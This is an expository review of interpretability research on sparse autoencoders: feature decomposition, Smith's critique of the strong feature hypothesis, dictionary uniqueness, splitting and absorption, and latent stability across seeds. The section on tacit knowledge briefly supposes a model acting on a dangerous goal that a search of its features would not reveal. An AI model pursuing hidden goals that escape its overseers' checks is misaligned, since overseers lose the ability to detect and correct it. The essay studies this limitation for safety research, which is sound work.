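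This is much easier to follow than a list of eigenvalues, and it works for features that aren't single tokens. But Olah describes what he expects these matrices to look like and doesn't report measurements of them. The earlier analysis had found the mechanism without a list of features, in models simple enough to allow the shortcut above.

#### Weights that don't mean anything

Knowing the features doesn't make every weight meaningful. Suppose the car example has a third feature, "smoke", with the direction (0.28, 0.96). Its weight to the car neuron is 1.4 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.2. Because there are only two coordinates, the weight from smoke has to be 0.2 once the weights from wheels and windows are both 1. It may therefore do nothing useful in the network, even though it looks like a rule that smoke is weak evidence of a car.

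Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this kind of connection an interference weight and consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by explaining behaviour on one example at a time, but Olah originally argued that there are too many examples for that.

### Does the decomposition exist?

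Olah's argument supports the claim that if we are going to understand a network by reading its weights, we have to divide its activations into parts we can understand. It doesn't show that such parts exist. The analogy with programs doesn't show this either, because nobody wrote source code for a neural network. A compiled program normally began as source code in which somebody gave the variables names and purposes, so the reverse engineer knows there is something to recover.

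Even a program written by people may have variables that are hard to interpret. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles a message into a short code. Its program is brief, and every variable has an exact definition. But if we stop the program halfway, we usually can't say what a variable represents about the message except by repeating the calculation that produced it.

Olah asks his readers to "assume for a moment" that networks can be understood in terms of interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues are similarly cautious. They take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, although they think that finding similar features in different models counts in favour of the first view.

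"Towards Monosemanticity" considers a decomposition useful if it meets three conditions. People should be able to describe the inputs that activate each feature and the effects it has on later layers, and the two descriptions should fit together. The features should also account for a significant part of what the layer does, which researchers can measure by how well the model still predicts text when they replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction. Without this last condition, a researcher could perfectly describe the latent for Arabic script and a thousand others but leave most of the layer unexplained. Other researchers try to decompose the parameters instead of the activations, which avoids Olah's conclusion but still assumes that the parameters divide into understandable parts.

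Researchers have found interpretable directions, and Bricken and colleagues also think it natural to infer from them that there is a "basic set" of directions from which the others are built. The inference is plausible, but a few meaningful directions could exist without a complete set.

### Smith's separation of the claims

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that interpretability researchers often make this kind of leap. Lewis Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, including on sparse autoencoders, but wrote the essay in his own name. He separates four claims that people tend to accept together: superposition, the weak linear representation hypothesis (some or many features are directions), the strong linear representation hypothesis (all or the vast majority are), and what he calls the monosemanticity assumption (each direction stands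 for one thing that people can understand in isolation).

Smith accepts the weak hypothesis as well supported and has few objections to superposition. He thinks the other two claims are probably false. Either could be true without the other, because a network might compute entirely with directions that nobody understands, or with understandable units that it stores in a more complicated way than as directions.

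Together, the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis. He suspects that few researchers would defend it explicitly, but that some of their plans depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. If only the weak hypothesis is true, researchers could finish the list and still miss whatever makes the model dangerous.

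Later work has adopted Smith's distinction, sometimes with significant changes. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define the strong version as a claim about *all* features and cite counterexamples, such as a circular representation of the days of the week. One counterexample refutes their version but not Smith's, which is a claim about all or "the vast majority" of features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but its version also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled, which makes it easier to refute.

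The weak version has the opposite problem of being hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another feature or another model, and they question whether the claim should be called a hypothesis. A single example proves the literal claim that *some* features are directions, but that claim is too weak to justify using the same methods on everything else. Smith later conceded in the discussion under his essay that the evidence mainly shows that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples, and that he may have claimed more than this.

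### A catalogue of features without their uses

Smith also doubts that a complete catalogue of features would amount to understanding. He cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't grasp that this is the opposite of a number system. A list of millions of labelled features might have the same fault, especially if it leaves out what the network does with them.

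A variable can also have a clear function without representing anything in the input or output. If a program repeats a step ten times, it needs a counter, but we can only understand the counter by understanding the loop. Researchers who label latents by reading the text that activates them would probably not recognise such a variable. Smith noticed a milder problem in small language models called Pythia. In the circuit he was studying, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but they had a more specific role in the examples that activated them most strongly.

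He concludes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, a phrase he adapts from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Olah's note similarly describes variables as ultimately getting their meaning from the operations that use them. So this objection applies more to how researchers label features than to Olah's argument for looking for them.

### Knowledge that has no unit of its own

Smith's most important objection is that a network may behave according to something it doesn't represent as a unit. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". If a chess player had to look up a rule about knights before moving one, she would also need to know how to apply the rule. If that took another rule, the chain would never end. At some point she must be able to act without looking up a rule, and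 Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

Smith's clearest example of a tacit reason is AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose a program like this examines 10,000 positions after move A and another 10,000 after move B, finds average values of 0.62 and 0.58, and plays A. We can read off the two averages, so the program explicitly represents that A is better. But the reason A is better is spread over 20,000 positions, and there may be no place where the program represents it. Smith uses the example only to prove that tacit reasons are possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights.

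The example is compatible with Olah's argument, because dividing memory into variables works here: we can explain every step of the search using variables such as the current position and its estimated value. But the example contradicts the further assumption that everything a system knows, or every reason it acts on, has its own variable. The plan to check a list of features for safety depends on this assumption. Smith compares the case to bacteria, which behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success without representing this goal anywhere. Similarly, a model might act as if it had a dangerous goal even though a search for a feature representing that goal would find nothing.

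Researchers usually look for features first and then study the circuits that connect them, but Smith thinks circuits may sometimes come first in the explanation, with features as a by-product. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open whether the feature responds to individual letters or to grammar, which is most of what we would want to know.

Smith doesn't recommend giving up the search for features. If researchers only want to find examples of worrying behaviour, explicit representations may be enough. He objects to treating the search as a guarantee that nothing is missing.

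### The replies to Smith

In the discussion under the essay, one reader asked whether any experiment could show that the strong hypothesis was false, rather than true with features people don't understand. Smith thought that finding a structure that clearly did something useful without manipulating directions would count against the hypothesis, whether or not anyone could interpret the structure. The reader suggested that the ordinary ReLU layers of a transformer were already an example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said that researchers had perhaps been too quick to accept the alternative from *Toy Models of Superposition*, that these layers approximately manipulate features in superposition and everything else behaves like noise.

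Another reader defended directions by pointing out that when a network chooses between two outcomes, a single direction is perpendicular to the boundary between them. This is a good reason to expect directions to matter, but it doesn't show that these directions are features. In the car example, the boundary between the neuron firing and staying off is perpendicular to (1.4, −0.2), the sum of the directions for wheels and windows. The network uses this direction to make a decision, even though it is a mixture of the two. Smith gave more weight to examples researchers had found, such as a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

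Smith later wished his essay had said that the strong hypothesis was wrong, not just that it could be. He had come to think that an infinite regress was probably fatal to any version that included monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Anyone who treats the feature as a complete explanation of understanding faces this regress. Olah can avoid it, because on his account a feature doesn't have to understand anything. Later weights respond to the feature, and the chain ends when the model produces an output.

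Smith thinks it is easier to defend the more modest view that networks mainly compute with directions, which people may not understand, but he is sceptical of this too. He argues that the stronger versions of the linear hypothesis seem to predict a true set of features, which a large and well-tuned sparse autoencoder ought to converge on. In the discussion, he said he knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models.

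## Whether a representation has one correct set of units

SAEs might not converge on a single true set of features, partly because very different sets of units can describe the same activation vectors exactly.

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Suppose a network classifies objects as blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs or red cubes. One of its layers represents each object by two numbers. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube, so a blue egg is (1, 1) and a red cube is (−1, −1). The next layer reads colour from the first number and shape from the second. Suppose also that we set these weights by hand, so there is no doubt that the network works this way.

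An SAE with four latents could learn the properties blue, red, egg and cube, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It could also learn the four objects, with directions of length 1 along the diagonals. Both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly. For a blue egg,

$$(1,1) \;=\; 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1).$$

The property dictionary uses two active latents with a total activation of 2. The object dictionary uses one, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input exactly, so the SAE's loss is 2λ for properties and 1.41λ for objects. Training therefore favours the object dictionary at any λ. The next layer uses colour and shape, but the loss does not depend on the next layer.

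Independent component analysis gives the opposite answer because it looks for statistically independent components. If the four objects are equally common, colour and shape are independent, so the method recovers them. It would not recover the objects themselves, which are dependent because the presence of a blue egg rules out the other three.

The answer also depends on the network's other inputs. Suppose some inputs have one property without the other, such as a blue sky at (1, 0). The property dictionary represents the sky with a single latent at an activation of 1. The object dictionary represents it with the blue egg and blue cube latents at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. If a share $q$ of inputs have both properties, the average total activation is $1+q$ for the property dictionary and 1.41 for the object dictionary, so the property dictionary has the lower average when $q$ is below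 0.41. An SAE with eight latents could learn all the properties and all the objects and activate only one latent per input, which would give a lower average than either smaller dictionary.

### What the uniqueness theorems require

Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionary learning has only one solution under certain conditions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider data of the form $y = Aa$, where the $m$ columns of the matrix $A$ are the units and each list of strengths $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. They ask when any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data with at most $k$ active units must be the same as $A$, ignoring the order and scale of the columns. Scale is ignored because doubling a column's length and halving its strength gives the same vector.

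Like Hu and colleagues, Hillar and Sommer require that no two sparse combinations produce the same vector. Here this means that any $2k$ columns of $A$ must be linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. The data must also be rich enough. In one version of the theorem, it suffices to draw $k+1$ random examples for every possible set of $k$ active units, which means

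$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

examples in total. With 4,096 units and only three active at a time, there are about 11.4 billion such sets, and the theorem asks for four examples of each. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion vectors. More text wouldn't necessarily help, since some combinations may hardly ever occur. But these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer think that better proofs could reduce the number of examples.

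Uniqueness also depends on $k$. If latents can take negative values, two directions are enough for the eggs and cubes. With $k = 1$, the only solution is the two diagonals, one for blue eggs and red cubes and the other for red eggs and blue cubes. With $k = 2$, any two directions that aren't parallel can reconstruct every point, so colour and shape are only one of many solutions. In either case, the theorem doesn't support the claim that colour and shape are the real units.

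According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), the latents of a Top-k SAE would be unique up to order and scale if the SAE used exactly $k$ latents and had zero reconstruction error. SAEs for language models do have reconstruction error, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says researchers don't know whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet conditions of this kind. It also suggests that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to find the solutions that the theorems describe.

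#### From the world to the representation

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make a more ambitious case for recoverable units. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate each image. A theorem they draw on shows that, under suitable assumptions, a network trained to classify the images represents these variables up to a linear transformation. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then gives conditions for getting the variables back. If at most $K$ of $N$ variables are active, the representation needs a number of dimensions $M$ that satisfies

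$$M > C\,K\log\frac{N}{K}$$

for some constant $C$. Ignoring the constant, a hundred active variables out of a million need about 920 dimensions, which is fewer than many language models have.

The two steps don't fit together perfectly, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many dimensions as variables, but the second step is needed because there are fewer. The theorem also requires training to find the best possible solution, which real training may not do. And compressed sensing assumes that we know the feature directions. If we don't, we need dictionary learning, and its conditions must hold.

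Klindt and colleagues suggest that when SAEs find units that are not unique, the SAEs themselves may be the cause. They report that more expressive encoders recover sparse codes better. This explanation is plausible but hard to check on a real network, where nobody knows the hidden variables. They propose using interpretability as a substitute test, on the assumption that true features are easier to interpret than combinations of them. This test can distinguish an elephant detector from an elephant-or-ball detector, but it fails for the eggs and cubes because "blue egg" is as easy to understand as "blue".

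### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting was the first sign that SAEs might not produce a single set of units. Bricken and colleagues noticed it with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three in the 4,096-latent SAE, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text.

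This split seems to reflect a distinction the model uses. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token can't follow another, and the latent for digits lowers the score of further digits as the next token. Finer latents for technical text also make different predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while its counterpart for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Some latents merge as others split, so they don't form a neat tree.

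Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters, and a smaller SAE would use one latent for a whole cluster. Choosing the right number of latents would then matter less, because a small SAE would still provide a fair summary. They also acknowledged that "how many features are there?" might not be a well-posed question.

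They had expected separate features for "the" and for physics, and were surprised to find hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts. The sparsity penalty might be responsible, as with the eggs and cubes. But the model might also need the combination. If it represents "the" and physics separately, its scores for the next word are a sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text allows sharper predictions. They expect this second explanation to be partly true, so an SAE that split everything back into "the" and "physics" might lose a real unit.

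#### Latents with holes in them

A related problem, feature absorption, can occur within a single SAE. One latent might respond to words that start with S, and another to the word "short". The first latent often fails to activate on "short", even though it starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption can lower the SAE loss.

The calculation is nearly the same as for the eggs and cubes. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short". Most words that start with S give $w_1$, and the word "short" gives $w_1 + w_2$. If the latents match these directions, "short" needs both at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along $w_1 + w_2$, it can represent the word alone with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favors the second arrangement. The more often "short" appears,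 the more this arrangement reduces the penalty.

Anyone who used the general latent to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without warning. It is less clear whether the SAE has also misdescribed the network. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers measure absorption against probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, rather than against the model's own units. A high absorption rate shows that the latent doesn't match the category "starts with S", but not that the model has a unit for that category.

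#### How much the method imposes

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have under the usual loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. One result is that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is active. If a network has one feature for dogs and another for labradors, an optimal dictionary can't contain both, whatever the angle between their directions, because every labrador is a dog. The SAE must either split "dog" into breeds or turn it into "dog, but not a labrador". So splitting is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for dogs.

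An SAE trained on GPT-2 fits this analysis. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its latents and found no violations of the conditions on text like the SAE's training data, but some on French Wikipedia. There, a normally sparse latent for French loan words became active on much of the text, including everywhere that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was active. The conditions can therefore fail, and this SAE meets them on its training distribution because training has pushed it towards the optimum.

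The result for very wide dictionaries is stronger evidence against the conjecture about true features. Whenever two latents with different directions are active together, replacing them with one latent that points straight at the activation vector would lower the total activation, because a straight line is shorter than a path along the two directions. With enough latents, every vector can have its own. Only vectors on the same ray from the dictionary's bias can share a latent without loss. If the data lie on a few rays, a few latents are enough. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four ever became active. But with varied data, an SAE of unlimited size would be closer to a list of examples than to a list of features.

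These results apply to perfect solutions under a penalty on total activation. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Both the property latents and the object latents for eggs and cubes satisfy them, so the conditions can't be used to choose between the two.

### Comparing dictionaries by stitching them together

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

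The first method, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it is a *novel latent*, which carries information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, it is a *reconstruction latent*, which duplicates information the smaller SAE already represents and has to replace its counterparts there instead of being added alongside them.

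Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents in the larger SAE by direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold. They chose the thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, after looking at the data. They then linked similar latents across the two SAEs and swapped each linked group as a whole.

One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the SAE with 768 have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where the novel latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups, and both kinds of step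 improved the reconstruction on average.

The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete. Stitching can't show this for the largest SAE because there was no larger one to compare it with. But the error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there is little reason to think that 98,304 latents were enough.

Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes, a larger version of the eggs and cubes example, to illustrate what may have happened. A small SAE learns the six properties, and a larger one learns all nine combinations, such as "blue square". *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this feature composition and treats it as an obstacle to finding atomic units.

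### Taking latents apart again

If some latents in large SAEs are compositions, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. Their meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents for each latent.

A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

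To check that such examples weren't just lucky, they tested 1,000 randomly chosen latents. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

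Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic units. Small SAEs miss information that larger ones capture, but some of the units in larger SAEs are compositions of simpler ones.

The evidence for incompleteness seems stronger to me than the evidence against atomicity.

The meta-SAE explains 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half of what distinguishes the latents unexplained. A direction can also be close to a sum of others without the network using it as a sum. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features with similar effects on the output get similar directions, and a true "Einstein" unit would presumably share effects with units for scientists and for Germany. The meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, and like a small SAE, it probably splits "blue square" into "blue" and "square"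 because it has too few latents for every combination.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from SAEs of different sizes. They assume that atomic features exist, derive what SAEs should find if so, and test those predictions.

Their postulate is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. The representation of every input $x$ has the form $A\,z(x)$, where $A$ has $M$ columns and $z(x)$ has no negative entries and at most $K$ non-zero ones. $A$ must also keep different sparse combinations clearly apart. If the inputs cover the combinations of $K$ features richly enough, they prove that no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active units. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ units must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them. They call the features in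 $z$ atomic because of this result.

The richness condition blocks the trick with the eggs and cubes. One object latent was enough for a blue egg only because blue and egg always had the same strength. For a pale blue egg at (0.5, 1), the object dictionary needs both "blue egg" and some "red egg", so it no longer saves a latent. If strengths vary freely, no finite list of combinations can cover every case exactly, but a very long list can come close, which is how Dorrell's wide dictionaries get around the problem.

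Real SAEs are smaller than $M$ and only approximate, so the theorem that matters in practice is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. It states that an SAE with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers the most common atoms, and that a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. More exactly, the guarantee covers an atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

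where the sum runs over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common one. This is a weak guarantee. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom falls as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is 362 for the largest SAE in the study, before the unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

#### Three predictions

The theory implies that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and that large SAEs should contain both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

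About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a method that uses only variances and correlations, the median was 1 percent and the maximum was 15 percent.

They tested the third prediction on categories with known levels, such as places, species, and the first letters of words. At every level, average recovery was best in the two largest sizes. Some general latents disappeared and then came back. The table shows how often the best latent for the prefix "a" was active on four of its two-letter prefixes.

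| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent available, the SAE learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and loses the general latent. With three, it can learn all the atoms. Similarly, a latent in one of their smaller SAEs mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their largest SAE had separate latents for these.

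They also found that the dip in the middle vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. Shi and colleagues describe related work which found that SAEs mix correlated features when too few latents are active and produce other bad mixtures when too many are. That work concluded that many common SAEs allow too few.

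#### How strong the evidence is

A cosine similarity of 0.7, the threshold for counting two directions as a match, may be too low, since "blue" and "blue egg" have a similarity of 0.707. If a small SAE had learned the four properties and a larger one the four objects, all four latents would count as persistent even though every unit had changed. Comparing when latents are active is safer, since "blue" and "blue egg" have a correlation of only 0.58. By this measure, 60 percent of the latents persisted in one model and 66 percent in the other, so most of the result holds. The overlap between different texts also barely changed when the researchers accepted only pairs in which neither direction had another candidate match.

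Peng and colleagues differ from Leask and colleagues more in their conclusions than in their findings. Both groups found that larger SAEs keep much of what smaller ones learned and add new latents. Leask and colleagues interpret the rest as composition that gets worse with size, while Peng and colleagues interpret it as molecules that should break up once the SAE has enough latents and the right sparsity.

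A feature that persists across SAE sizes also may not be atomic, because a common mixture could survive at every size anyone has tried. The theory doesn't give unique directions for features in a hierarchy, because we can subtract some of the "pet" direction from "dog" and make up for it by raising the strength of "pet". It fixes only which inputs each feature is active on. The guarantee also requires the SAE's sparsity to match $K$, and nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

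Finally, both models in the study were embedding models. Peng and colleagues name the residual streams of language models as a natural next test. Results from embeddings may not carry over to them, because a vector that summarises a whole text serves a different purpose from one that helps to predict the next token.

### Units for a purpose

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers who need an SAE try several sizes and keep the one that works best for their task.

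This advice makes more sense given that researchers use "feature" in several senses. They often define features as the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, like the variables of a decompiled program. In practice, they tend to use the word for any noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that they can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Theoretical work such as *Toy Models of Superposition* takes the features as given.

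Computational primitives are hard to identify even in tiny networks. Researchers have studied one that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. They first described one of its layers as multiplying sines and cosines, without explaining how. A later proposal was that the layer computes each product $xy$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. Further work found that the layer approximates an integral instead. Each account fitted much of the behaviour, but only the last describes the operation that the layer performs.

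On the pragmatic view, features range from memorised cases to computational primitives. Suppose we have twenty images of the eggs and cubes, which also differ a little in texture and transparency. We could describe the network with twenty units, one for each image, with four units for the objects, or with two for colour and shape. All three descriptions can be accurate on those images, and each has its uses.

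Twenty units would be absurd here, but a network may have memorised some facts, such as the birthdays of celebrities, and one unit per fact is the right level of detail for those. Four units suit someone who wants to test the network. If it treats all blue eggs alike but differently from red eggs, a tester can check four cases instead of every image, much as software testers divide inputs into groups that should behave the same way. Colour and shape are better for predicting what the network will do with a new object. Someone using the object dictionary could only describe a blue sphere as part blue egg and part blue cube, while someone using the property dictionary could still describe it as blue.

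Most researchers could accept this much and still believe in real units. The last comparison even supports that belief, because colour and shape predict new cases better due to the next layer using them. The network as a whole may determine which units are correct, even though the activation vectors alone do not.

A defender can also say that a network may have one correct set of units even if SAEs fail to find it. SAE training rewards short descriptions, and Dorrell's analysis shows that this alone produces splitting and absorption, whatever the network's units are. Something similar might explain why different random seeds lead to different latents. If so, better methods might remove the problem. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports less composition and absorption after a change to the training objective, both in a version of Gemma 2 and in a larger model. However, it measures composition by how closely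 each latent's direction resembles its nearest neighbour's, and the property latents and the object latents for eggs and cubes both get a perfect score on that measure.

The reply is fair, but it could be used to excuse any failure. If every new method also gave inconsistent results, a defender could blame that method too. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by stating in advance what should happen as SAEs grow. It would have counted against their theory if general latents had never reappeared or if few latents had persisted.

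## Whether the same units recur across runs and models

If a representation has one correct set of units and SAEs can find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn mostly the same latents. Researchers can test this by retraining the SAE on the same network. Comparing separately trained networks is a different test, because an unreliable method might miss units that the networks share.

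### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latent 12 in one SAE has no special connection to latent 12 in another, because reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes. Researchers usually look for a latent's counterpart by comparing decoder directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

They also need a rule for pairing latents. Suppose two latents in SAE A have these similarities to two latents in SAE B:

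| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each A latent to its nearest neighbour pairs both with B1, which a one-to-one assignment does not allow. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the assignment with the highest total without trying every one. A stricter rule is to keep only pairs in which each latent is the other's nearest neighbour, which here leaves just A1 and B1.

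Most studies then count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. Unrelated directions are almost never that similar, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match.

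A match could still pair different units, such as "blue" and "blue egg", so Lim and colleagues also compared when the matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for a latent's second-best match. So latents matched at a similarity of 0.7 usually respond to the same thing.

### Training the dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

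Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30 percent. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer slowly raised the share of latents found in at least one other SAE, but with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

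Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, seem interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words. Someone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

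Overlap depends heavily on how the SAE is designed and trained. Adding latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced overlap, while training longer increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty agreed more than Top-k SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90 percent of latents were shared, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found far lower rates, matching only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of latents across seeds in versions of Gemma 3 and Llama, using mutual nearest neighbours. The matching rule probably explains little of the difference, because one-to-one assignment is strict too. Short training may be a cause. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia 70M, among latents that recurred in either both or neither of the other runs, the share that recurred in both rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens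 to 76 percent after a billion.

The number of active latents affects recurrence even more. With 64 active at a time, 64 percent of all latents recurred in both other runs, compared with 56 percent with 128 active and 3 percent with 256. With 256 active, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent recurred.

The uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer suggests why. It requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent when $k$ units are active, which is impossible here for any $k$ above 256 because this layer of Pythia has 512 dimensions. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. Roughly 77 to 141 latents were active at once in a layer of 128 dimensions, where the equivalent limit is 64, and only 1 to 2 percent of latents matched across seeds. These were ReLU SAEs, so ReLU SAEs don't learn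 the same latents across seeds in every setting.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced the question of how much two SAEs share with a separate measurement for each latent. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent $i$ in one of them, they estimated a reappearance probability,

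$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}.$$

A latent counts as stable if its stability score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average score was about 0.75, with 52 percent of latents stable and 10 percent unstable. Latents recurred more than in Paulo and Belrose's study, though the SAEs were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results.

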